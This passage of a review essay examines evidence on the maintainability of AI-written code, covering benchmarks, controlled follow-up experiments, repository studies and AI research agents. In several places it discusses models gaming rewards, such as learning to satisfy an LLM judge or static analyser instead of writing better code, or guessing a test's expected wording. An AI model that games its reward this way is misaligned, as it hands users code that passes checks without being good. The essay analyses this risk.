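              << "Other tools may reject the file.\n";

// The pattern in Claude Opus 4.8's patches
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other tools may reject the file.\n";
```

std::cerr refers to standard error directly, so both versions print the same text in the same place. A test of the program's output cannot distinguish them.

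The second version works only as long as LOG_WARNING and std::cerr write to the same place. If a programmer later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a log file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file while the rest still appears on the screen. The six-branch parcel function had the same problem, but this example comes from a real code base.

The criterion was a blocker, so patches with this pattern scored zero even if everything else about them was right, which is debatable. The instructions were to use the new function for every warning, which supports the maintainer. But according to the same instructions, warnings always go to standard error, so the agent had some basis for its assumption. Another maintainer might have merged the patch and asked for a tidier version later.

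To measure maintainability in advance in this example, the maintainer had to know the project well enough to foresee a likely change and then write a criterion that is useless for any other task. Checking for the fault is easy once somebody has thought of it.

### What the scores can support

In June 2026, Lu and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8 per cent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 per cent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 per cent on the hardest 50. On the hardest 50, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7 per cent. Each figure is the average of five attempts per task, at the reasoning effort that suited the model best.

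Cognition later revised the benchmark, and version 1.1 gives zero to runs in which the agent consulted online sources that contained the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the latest scores on version 1.1 are 54.6 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Comparing these with the June scores does not measure progress, because the June scores come from the original version.

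Version 2.0 has larger tasks and more blockers, and it puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, an issue may describe a bug in one part of the code when a similar part has the same bug, and a thorough agent will fix both. Fixing both bugs affects whether the code works, so a score on version 2.0 also combines correctness with design.

Cognition has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells a coding agent, Devin, and argues in its announcements that existing benchmarks miss what its customers need. Devin is also one of the programs it uses to run the models. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn them in training, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking the criteria. Its headline claim about accuracy is unclear, because in the June announcement it first gives 81 per cent as the reduction in false positives compared with SWE-bench Pro, another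 benchmark, and later as the reduction in errors of both kinds compared with several benchmarks.

The code-quality items depend on an LLM judge, which may respond to surface cues, as automated scorers did when Liu and colleagues put comments back into code. A specific criterion, such as "the whole warning uses LOG_WARNING", leaves less room for this than a general question about readability. The June announcement gives no figure for how often the judge agrees with maintainers on these items. Developers could also use criteria like these as a training reward, but a model may then learn to satisfy the judge instead of writing better code.

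Merged code is evidently an imperfect standard too. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, and FrontierCode supports this finding. In 60 per cent of the original FrontierCode tasks, the reference solution differs from the code that the project had merged, and Cognition reports that its checks often found overlooked cases in merged code. In one instance, an AI agent found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the project.

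### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, takes its tasks from the history of real projects. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, each task is based on a change that included new tests, which fail on the old code and pass on the new. An agent solves the task if its patch passes those tests and doesn't break the older ones.

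The original programmer usually wrote the new tests for one particular solution. Suppose the issue is that the parcel function doesn't report an error when it gets an unknown region, and the programmer's test checks for the words "Unknown region". A patch that reports "No such region" fixes the issue but fails the test.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4 per cent of the total. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

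Some of the broken tasks had tests that required details missing from the instructions, and others had instructions that left out a requirement or were misleading about the intended behaviour. Any of these faults can make a good patch fail. Other tasks had tests that checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1 per cent, so the engineers were either better at noticing what the tests had missed or readier to object to it.

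The best models' pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 per cent must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests would explain some of those passes. On tasks with overly strict tests, a model may have guessed the expected details or seen the original solution in training.

Tests like these would do particular harm as a training reward. Suppose eight patches are all correct but only one uses the wording that the test expects. Under GRPO, that patch gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, the same as if they had not worked. A well-designed patch with the wrong wording would get a lower reward than a poor one with the right wording, so training would push the model towards guessing what the tester wrote.

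False negatives, meaning valid patches that fail the tests, could also have exaggerated METR's gap, because METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every failing patch. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue (3.7 per cent), and correcting for this hardly changes the results. However, the sample is small and METR did not choose it at random. Even with a random sample of this size, the true rate could be as high as 19 per cent, which would cut the adjusted gap by about half.

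### Why reviewers can't identify the cause

A maintainer who reads a patch can see that it duplicates a function or ignores the project's conventions, but cannot tell whether the model learned the habit from public code or from training on tests. The model may also have lacked information that regular contributors have.

Comparing models from different companies also can't isolate the effect of one kind of reward. GPT-5's code quality was poorer than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but the two models differ in their training data, their size and probably every stage of their training.

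A maintainer who rejects code for poor design is also partly predicting how the code will change. The jsonschema maintainer expects that someone may eventually change where warnings go. If nobody does, the stray std::cerr lines will do the project almost no harm. The only way to find out how much harm such faults do is to have people or agents change the code.

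## Experiments that change the code later

The most direct way to test maintainability is to ask someone to change the code, then record whether the change works, how long it takes and what else breaks. This measures how hard the code is to change instead of predicting it.

A change may take three hours because the code is bad or because the change itself is hard. Experimenters can separate these causes by having equally capable people or agents make the same change to different versions of the code. They also need to test many different changes, because a design that suits one change may not suit another.

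### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 36 programming problems whose requirements grow in stages. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to find text in Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches that match the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds its first version around Python will have to rewrite much of it later.

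Each problem has three to eight stages, called checkpoints, and there are 196 checkpoints in total. The agent starts with an empty folder and extends its own code at each later checkpoint. It gets no record of its earlier sessions, so it has to work out from the code how the program works. The instructions describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose the design itself. It never sees the tests.

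A checkpoint counts as solved if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. In the May 2026 version of the paper, which compares 15 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved the most checkpoints, at 14.8 per cent. No model solved every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1 per cent of checkpoints, but in nearly half of those cases the program failed an older test, because the agent had either broken an earlier feature or never got it right.

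Across models, the share of checkpoints with working core features fell from 64.6 per cent at the start of a problem to 35.5 per cent at the end, and the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. Bad code could explain both changes, but so could harder requirements. Orlanski and colleagues chose not to give agents a clean version of the program between checkpoints, because that would have removed the effects of the agents' early decisions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the agents would have done at the last checkpoint if they had started it with better code.

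### Erosion and verbosity

The benchmark also scores the code itself. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already very complex. Each function f has a mass, which depends on its cyclomatic complexity, CC, and its number of lines of source code, SLOC:

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

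Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and five functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200. Each small one has a mass of 4 × 5 = 20, or 100 for all five. Erosion is 200/300, or 67 per cent. If a programmer splits the large function into four, each with 25 lines and a complexity of 5 or 6, erosion falls to zero. The six-branch parcel function would not add to erosion either, because its complexity of 7 is below the cut-off.

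Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. If a 200-line program has 50 lines that match a pattern and 40 that duplicate other code, and 10 lines are in both groups, verbosity is 80/200, or 40 per cent.

Erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. In one problem, the main function of a program by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own code, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

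However, erosion hardly predicted how agents did on the next checkpoint. Its correlation with passing that checkpoint was −0.018, and its correlation with the checkpoint's cost was 0.167. Program length predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. These correlations mix problems and checkpoints of different difficulty, which could hide a real effect of erosion or exaggerate the effect of length. Still, a rise in erosion is weak evidence that the code had become harder for agents to change. Erosion might matter more to human maintainers, who took no part in the experiment.

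### Agents' programs and human projects

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each project's history and treated the commits like an agent's checkpoints.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
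| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

The difference in average levels is large. Only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the agents' average. One of them is Hugging Face's transformers library, which keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. Its maintainers may well have duplicated the code on purpose.

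The difference in speed is harder to interpret. Each step for an agent adds a batch of new features, while a step in a human project is the gap between two sampled commits. A single change moves the average less in a large, old project than in a small, new program. The researchers also based some of their 137 patterns on code that agents had written, so the verbosity score may detect agents' bad habits more reliably than people's.

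### Asking for better code

In the main experiment, the default prompt told agents only to implement the specification. A second, "anti-slop" prompt also told them to avoid problems such as oversized functions, deep nesting, long chains of if-statements and variables used only once. A third, "plan-first" prompt also told them to plan before coding and tidy up afterwards. The table shows results for the default prompt and then the anti-slop prompt.

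| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

The models can evidently write tidier code than they do by default, which supports METR's view that better prompts would fix many of the faults its maintainers found. But the prompts mostly improved the code's starting point. The code then got worse at about the same rate as without them, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt scored better at the end than at the start.

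The anti-slop prompt also names many of the features that the two measures count, so better scores do not necessarily mean that the code was easier to extend. Even if it was, the agents did not solve more checkpoints. GPT-5.5 solved 18 of the 196 checkpoints with this prompt, compared with 29 without it. The plan-first prompt lowered the share of solved checkpoints by an average of 3.6 points across the three models. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the loss could be chance. Both prompts left the success rate on core features within four points of the original, and together they raised the cost per checkpoint by about 12 per cent.

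### The same change on human and agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, provide the comparison that Orlanski and colleagues' benchmark lacks. They started with tasks from four existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and turned each task into two steps:

1. They removed the contents of the functions that the task concerned, leaving the names and inputs in place. A language model described what the missing code should do, and an agent wrote it again.
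2. The same model then tried to resolve the benchmark's original issue twice, once starting from the agent's code and once from the human code.

The researchers kept a task only if the agent's version passed all the tests for existing behaviour and still failed the tests for the new issue. The only difference in the second step was therefore who had written the functions, and both versions had passed their tests.

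All four models produced a usable first version for 406 tasks. Adding up the results by type of task gives these totals:

| Model | Resolved on human code | Resolved on agent code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.2% | 47.0% | −6.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 46.1% | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 52.2% | 42.6% | −9.6 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53.4% | 47.3% | −6.2 points |

The average success rate fell from 51 to 46 per cent. It fell in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, an ICML conference abstract on what appears to be the same experiment, reports drops of 1 to 13 points and describes the effect as consistent. "Consistent" is too strong, because GPT-5 resolved the same number of tasks on either kind of code. Some of the larger drops also involve very few tasks. GPT-5's 12.5-point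 drop on one benchmark is a difference of two tasks out of 16.

The effect was smallest for bug fixes, at 4.1 points on average, and largest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), at 8.2 points. This makes sense if refactoring depends more on the structure of the existing code, but there were only 70 refactoring tasks.

Each agent had one attempt per task and starting version, so chance also affected the results. In the full set of runs, which includes tasks that not every model could use, an agent's two attempts at the same task had different outcomes 454 times. The agent succeeded only on the human code in 292 of these cases and only on the agent code in 162. If the starting version made no difference, the split should have been roughly even.

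The human code may have been easier to extend for reasons other than better design. People wrote the rest of each project, and the tests for the new issue, to fit the human version. That version may also have been in the models' training data, since the projects are public.

### Small differences in behaviour

Patel and colleagues then looked for features that predicted which version would succeed when the outcomes differed. The complexity and length of the agent's first version, relative to the human one, did not predict this. But when an LLM judge found that the agent had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high. A researcher checked 50 of the judge's labels and found 48 correct.

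A small change to the parcel function shows how this can happen:

```python
# An unknown region causes an error
rate = RATES[region, weight_class]

# An unknown region gets a rate of zero
rate = RATES.get((region, weight_class), 0)
```

Both lines pass the six tests, which use only known regions. Suppose the firm later wants its website to show a message when a customer enters an unknown region. With the first line, a programmer can catch the error and show the message. The second line raises no error, and the customer sees a price of zero.

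Test rewards could encourage this habit, as they could encourage broad error handlers, but models may also have picked it up from public code.

Such changes explain only part of the gap. In a second check, an LLM judge reviewed 262 cases in which only the human version had succeeded and the agent's version differed notably. The judge traced the failed test to that difference in 54 cases (21 per cent) and found no connection in 74 per cent. The human version was also more likely to be the only one to succeed when the second patch was longer or the task was easier. But the study tested twelve features, so the result for patch length (p = 0.042) could easily be chance.

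Complexity and verbosity rose more when agents built on agent-written code, according to the conference abstract. But those measures barely predicted failure in this experiment, and erosion barely predicted it in Orlanski and colleagues' benchmark. A static analyser may therefore miss much of what makes the next change fail, at least when an agent makes that change.

### Developers who extend each other's code

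*Echoes of AI* tested later changes with human programmers. In the first phase, programmers added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned these solutions to other programmers, who had to extend the search, without AI, to take cost into account. Of the 75 programmers who finished the second phase, 40 worked on code written with AI help and 35 on code written without.

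| Result of the second phase | Code written with AI help | Code written without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 min | 173 min | 0.56 |
| Average CodeHealth (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median share of lines the tests ran | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Average self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

CodeHealth is a score from a static analyser made by CodeScene, where the lead researcher works. None of the differences is statistically significant.

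AI help may still make a difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for completion time runs from 90 minutes faster on the AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. The researchers had planned for 128 programmers in this phase but had only 75, which gave them a good chance of detecting only fairly large effects, of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The times are also imprecise, because about half of all participants took breaks and the researchers mostly estimated those participants' times instead of using the recorded ones.

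Only a third of the programmers invited to the second phase submitted a working solution. This could hide part of the effect, because anyone who gave up on hard code would not appear in the results. The first phase was not randomised. Programmers who liked AI assistants used them, and fewer of these programmers were advanced in Java. A separate analysis that adjusted for skill also found no clear effect on completion time.

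The code did differ in structure. Programmers who extended AI-assisted code made an overly complex method worse in 55 per cent of cases, often by adding another branch to the search function, compared with 31 per cent for code written without AI. But they also removed such methods more often, in 20 per cent of cases compared with 9 per cent. Passing many separate numbers and pieces of text between small functions was a more common fault in code written without AI, appearing in 26 per cent of the extended solutions, compared with 8 per cent for AI-assisted code.

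### Why the results differ

The null result in *Echoes of AI* is compatible with the drop from 51 to 46 per cent that Patel and colleagues found. By a common conversion, that drop is an effect of about 0.12 standard deviations. The *Echoes of AI* trial had only a 17 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and an even smaller chance of detecting one of 0.12.

The trial also tested something different from the other two experiments. Its programmers decided what to accept from their assistants, which in late 2024 were mostly tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. One participant with 30 years' experience had to keep reminding the assistant to follow current best practice, and wrote that pointing out poor code was enough to get something better. The agents in the other experiments worked alone, so nobody corrected a weak design before the next change.

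It also matters whether a person or an agent makes the later change. A programmer may notice that an unknown region gets a price of zero and spend some time fixing it, while an agent may leave the mistake in place and fail a test. The trial measured only how long successful changes took, while Patel and colleagues counted successes and failures. They did not have people extend the agents' code, because recruiting enough developers would have been too expensive. There is therefore still little evidence from controlled experiments on how much trouble an autonomous agent's code causes a human maintainer.

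The size of the job may also affect the results. The recipe application had about 2,500 lines of code, and each programmer made one change. Patel and colleagues used much larger public projects but also made only one later change. Orlanski and colleagues studied longer series of changes but had no human version for comparison. A small disadvantage after one change could grow over twenty changes, or it could disappear the next time an agent rewrites the function.

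### Applying the method to training

None of these experiments varied how a model was trained, so they cannot show that test rewards made its code harder to change.

Patel and colleagues' method could answer the question if researchers compared versions from two copies of one model, saved before and after training on tests alone, rather than a human version and an agent's. One separate agent would then make the same later change to both versions. This would remove any advantage the human version had from being the one the project's developers built around.

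About 520 tasks would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if the two versions led to different outcomes as often as in Patel and colleagues' runs, with the same 64 to 36 per cent split. Two copies of one model are probably more alike than a person and an agent, so the number of tasks needed could be much higher. As with the expert comparison, the researchers would also need several training runs and a control copy trained with random rewards.

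## Data from projects that use AI coding tools

Real projects run for years, while controlled experiments on later changes to code cover hours or days of work. The people in these projects choose their AI tools, edit the output and decide how carefully to review it. Because the tools aren't assigned at random, researchers need another way to separate a tool's effects from those of the people and projects that adopt it.

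### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It dated each adoption by the first appearance of a configuration file that gives the agent its instructions. Most projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and half had three contributors or fewer.

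For comparison, the researchers selected 1,380 projects that never visibly adopted Cursor. They estimated each project's chance of adopting it from the project's age and its activity over the previous months, then matched adopters with comparison projects that had a similar chance and used the same programming language.

The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in projects that adopted Cursor with the change in similar projects that did not. Suppose an adopter's complexity score rises from 1,000 to 1,500, while the scores of similar projects rise from 1,000 to 1,200 over the same months. The adopter's score would presumably have risen by 20 per cent anyway, so the estimated effect of Cursor is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, or a 25 per cent increase. This comparison removes the effects of anything constant about a project, such as the team's habits, and of anything that affects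 all projects in the same month. The estimate is right only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without Cursor. Nobody can observe that, but the groups' trends did not differ significantly in the months before adoption.

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected and made 55 per cent more commits. Both gains disappeared after two months. The number of warnings from SonarQube, a static analyser, stayed above the expected level, as did its measure of how hard the code is to follow. The table shows the average effects after adoption, estimated with the researchers' main statistical method and two alternatives ("n.s." means not statistically significant).

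| Outcome | Main method | Standard regression | Separate estimate for each month's adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +28.6% | +82.7% | +53.6% |
| Commits | +2.6% (n.s.) | +17.8% | −0.7% (n.s.) |
| Analyser warnings | +30.3% | +18.5% | −10.5% (n.s.) |
| Complexity | +41.6% | +26.0% | −3.8% (n.s.) |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (n.s.) | +1.6% (n.s.) | −0.3% (n.s.) |

All three methods show that adopters wrote more code, but their results for quality differ. The third method, which avoids the bias that standard regression can have when an effect changes over time, shows no rise in warnings or complexity. He and colleagues suggest that it may have missed a real effect because many of the monthly groups contained fewer than 100 projects. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the method's 95 per cent confidence interval for complexity runs from about −23 to +20 per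 cent, well short of the main estimate. The third method also adjusts only for what projects were like before adoption, while the main one adjusts for later changes in size and activity. The researchers advise caution about the quality results in an appendix, but in their abstract they call the increases substantial and persistent.

### Complexity and later speed

A project that adds a lot of code usually gets more warnings and more complexity, even if each line is as good as before. In a second analysis, which adjusted for each project's size and its previous month's score, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings but still raised complexity by 9 per cent. So the extra warnings seem to come mainly from the extra code, while some of the extra complexity does not. It is unclear why this estimate is so much lower than the main method's 41.6 per cent, since that method also adjusted for lines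 of code. Part of the reason may be that the 9 per cent leaves out complexity that had built up in earlier months.

The researchers also tested whether complexity slowed projects down later. On a logarithmic scale, they estimated a coefficient of −0.718 for its effect on the lines added in the following month. If complexity doubles, the number of lines added is multiplied by

$$2^{-0.718} \approx 0.61$$

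which is a drop of 39 per cent. (The paper gives 64.5 per cent, but that is the increase that would follow from halving complexity.) By the same formula, a rise in complexity of 41.6 per cent would cut the lines added by about 22 per cent.

This is a real drawback if the estimate is right, but it is too small to explain why the gain in speed disappeared. In the same model, Cursor multiplied the lines added by about 2.8, so complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the gain. He and colleagues suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. The gain in speed continued in months when developers were still editing the configuration file.

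If many developers did stop, the lasting rise in complexity may partly be left over from one burst of work. Complex code stays in a project until somebody simplifies it, so total complexity can remain high without rising further.

### Tracing warnings to individual commits

Cursor's configuration file shows that a project used the tool, but not which code the tool wrote. For *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) instead collected 302,579 commits whose records named one of five AI assistants, from 6,299 GitHub projects. They ran static analysers on the changed files as they were immediately before and after each commit. They attributed a warning to the commit if it appeared only afterwards and was on a line the commit had changed.

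The study found 484,366 such warnings. About 89 per cent were code smells, which are signs of poor structure or style that may not cause any fault. Only 9.1 per cent of the commits introduced any warnings, and those commits introduced 17.5 on average.

The most common warning, with 41,374 cases, was for overly broad error handling. In one case, Claude Code wrote a handler for ArchiveBox, a web-archiving program, that silently ignored every error while loading a data file. Rewarding models for passing tests could reinforce this kind of habit. The ArchiveBox developers fixed the handler within hours. Another agent, Devin, introduced an undefined variable into a different project, where it stayed for 42 days.

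Of the warnings that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7 per cent were still present in the latest version of the project. The share was 21.3 per cent for warnings less than three months old and 22.8 per cent for those more than nine months old. If the two groups are otherwise similar, most warnings that disappear do so within three months, and those that remain after that tend to stay. Some disappeared only because somebody deleted or rewrote the whole file.

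To check their method, the researchers inspected 99 warnings by hand. They judged 86 per cent to be real problems and found that the automatic tracking was right about survival in 85 per cent of cases. Their accuracy figures imply that about 48 of the 99 had survived, a share roughly twice the overall one. A few commits with very many short-lived warnings may lower the overall share.

Liu and colleagues did not compare these commits with human ones, because developers often use AI without leaving a record, so a group of apparently human commits would include AI-written code. A survival rate of 22.7 per cent could therefore be better or worse than usual. The AI-authored commits removed 439,817 code smells, 7,069 more than they introduced, though a commit that simply deletes code counts as removing any smells in it. They introduced more correctness and security problems than they removed, with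 about 1.5 security problems introduced for each one removed.

In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) report that agents' contributions had more churn than people's, meaning that developers later changed or deleted more of the agents' code. This could be a sign of poor quality, but agents may also work more often on new features that would change a lot anyway.

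### Twice the pull requests, with no more reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technical chief announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and about 90 per cent of all pull requests were labelled as written by AI.

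The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use increased output by 46 per cent, though some alternative methods gave smaller and less certain effects. The added pull requests were larger than earlier ones, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. If the new code had often failed soon after release, developers would have had to undo more of it. The share of pull requests that reviewers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which the researchers call essentially flat. Over the next two weeks, developers did not follow AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than with new features. These results count against a simple account in which AI tools make code worse and it soon starts to break.

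Reverts are much weaker evidence about maintainability. Developers revert a change when it causes trouble and undoing it is easier than repairing it. If a programmer overlooks one of the parcel function's six copied branches a year later, the firm will correct that branch rather than revert the pull request that created all six. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their measures do not capture maintainability and cannot rule out a loss of quality.

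Merge rates are also hard to interpret because the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and it relied increasingly on automated review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may not have considered its design, so the merge rate could have stayed about the same even if the code had become harder to maintain.

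Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the increase was only 12 per cent and was not statistically significant. AI tools may be less helpful with code that has accumulated years of complications, but the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which could explain the difference. If age is the reason, the gains could shrink as the newer repositories get older, but the data cover too short a period to show whether they do.

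### Far more code, somewhat more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code produced with AI tools ends up in finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, including when they started using AI tools. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

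Their figures combine the effects of tools that complete code as a developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The number of new apps also rose in most of the four app marketplaces examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four.

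Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the code, combine it with the rest of the project and prepare a release, and extra code is a poor substitute for this work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all. Suppose that 1 per cent more code initially raises the output of the next stage by 0.5 per cent. With this elasticity and no extra human effort, even an unlimited supply of code could raise that output by only

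$$(1 - 0.5)^{-1/3} - 1 \approx 26\%$$

This explanation works even if AI-written code is as good as other code. Poor code could add to the bottleneck by making review and integration harder, but the researchers inferred quality only from ratings and downloads, so they can't tell whether the new apps got little use because they were bad or because people had not found them yet.

The amount of code affects maintenance in any case. By these averages, adopters wrote about 13 times as many lines per release as before. They will have deleted or replaced some of those lines, but somebody has to maintain the rest.

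### Other explanations for the patterns

Developers and projects that adopt AI tools differ from those that don't. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the early adopters submitted far more pull requests than their colleagues even before they used AI. In the Cursor study, adopting projects had about three times as many GitHub stars on average as the matched projects. Comparing changes over time removes constant differences, but a team might adopt Cursor because it is about to expand its project, which would have become more complex even without Cursor.

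*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines the public repositories of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for much of it. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30 per cent, but it was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before AI-written pull requests were detectable.

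In open-source projects more broadly, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without any explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code got through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. When people do review AI-written code, they may put more effort into it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that such code needed 11.8 per cent more rounds of review. Even if models wrote code as well as people do, projects could get worse because reviewers let more bad code through.

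The Cursor data end in August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. The researchers suggest that the added complexity may come from training that rewards passing tests over readability. This is plausible, but Cursor offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the researchers did not know which ones the developers had used or how any of them had been trained.

Analyser warnings are also a proxy for maintainability. A count of warnings can give an unused variable the same weight as a serious design fault. In the controlled follow-up tasks, complexity barely predicted whether the next change would succeed. Models trained with an analyser's score as a reward can also learn to satisfy the analyser without writing better code.

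### Figures from vendors

Companies that sell code-analysis tools publish their own figures. GitClear reports that developers are copying and pasting code more often and moving or reorganising it less. Sonar, which makes SonarQube, reports that a newer model passed more tests than its predecessor but made more severe mistakes. Kadam treats both reports as grey literature, which offers weaker guarantees about method than research papers do, and does not count them as evidence for or against any technique.

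Both companies profit when customers worry about code quality, so they have a reason to publish alarming results. GitClear's figures also show a trend over years when AI tools were spreading, but without a comparison group they cannot show that the tools caused it. Vendor data can still be useful in a better-designed study. Demirer and colleagues, for example, used Microsoft's records to find out when developers had adopted its tools, then measured the effects against a control group. The Cursor study also had a control group, and none of its three methods found a significant rise in duplicated code.

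## Research and other work that has no tests

Computers can check more of software than of most other work. A research paper has no test suite, so if models neglect what their rewards don't measure, the neglect should be worse in research. The evidence for this is thinner than for code, and consists mainly of two research projects, one researcher's account of his own work with AI agents, and a theoretical argument that existing experiments only partly support.

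### Scores, experiments and arguments

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote an essay on whether AI can automate alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He sorts work by how people can evaluate it. Some tasks have a number to raise, such as a benchmark score. What he calls normal science relies on experiments, which are harder to judge than a score, but he thinks people have a good record of judging this kind of work. People mostly have to evaluate conceptual research by thinking about its arguments, which he considers a comparatively weak method.

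Some coding work, such as raising the test pass rate, can be measured with a number. Finding out which of two designs is easier to change takes an experiment. Deciding which future changes a design should allow for is closer to conceptual work.

Carlsmith adds that people rarely judge a piece of work on its content alone. They trust a colleague's results partly because they have reason to think the colleague is trying to get them right. That kind of evidence is harder to get about an AI, so people may need to inspect its work more closely.

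### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers or remember them from training. One question was whether developers can split a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data.

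Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and graphics processors for experiments. The original authors then graded the resulting papers as conference reviewers would. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave the personality paper a 2 (reject) and the detector paper a 1 (strong reject).

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. The researchers fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable final draft.

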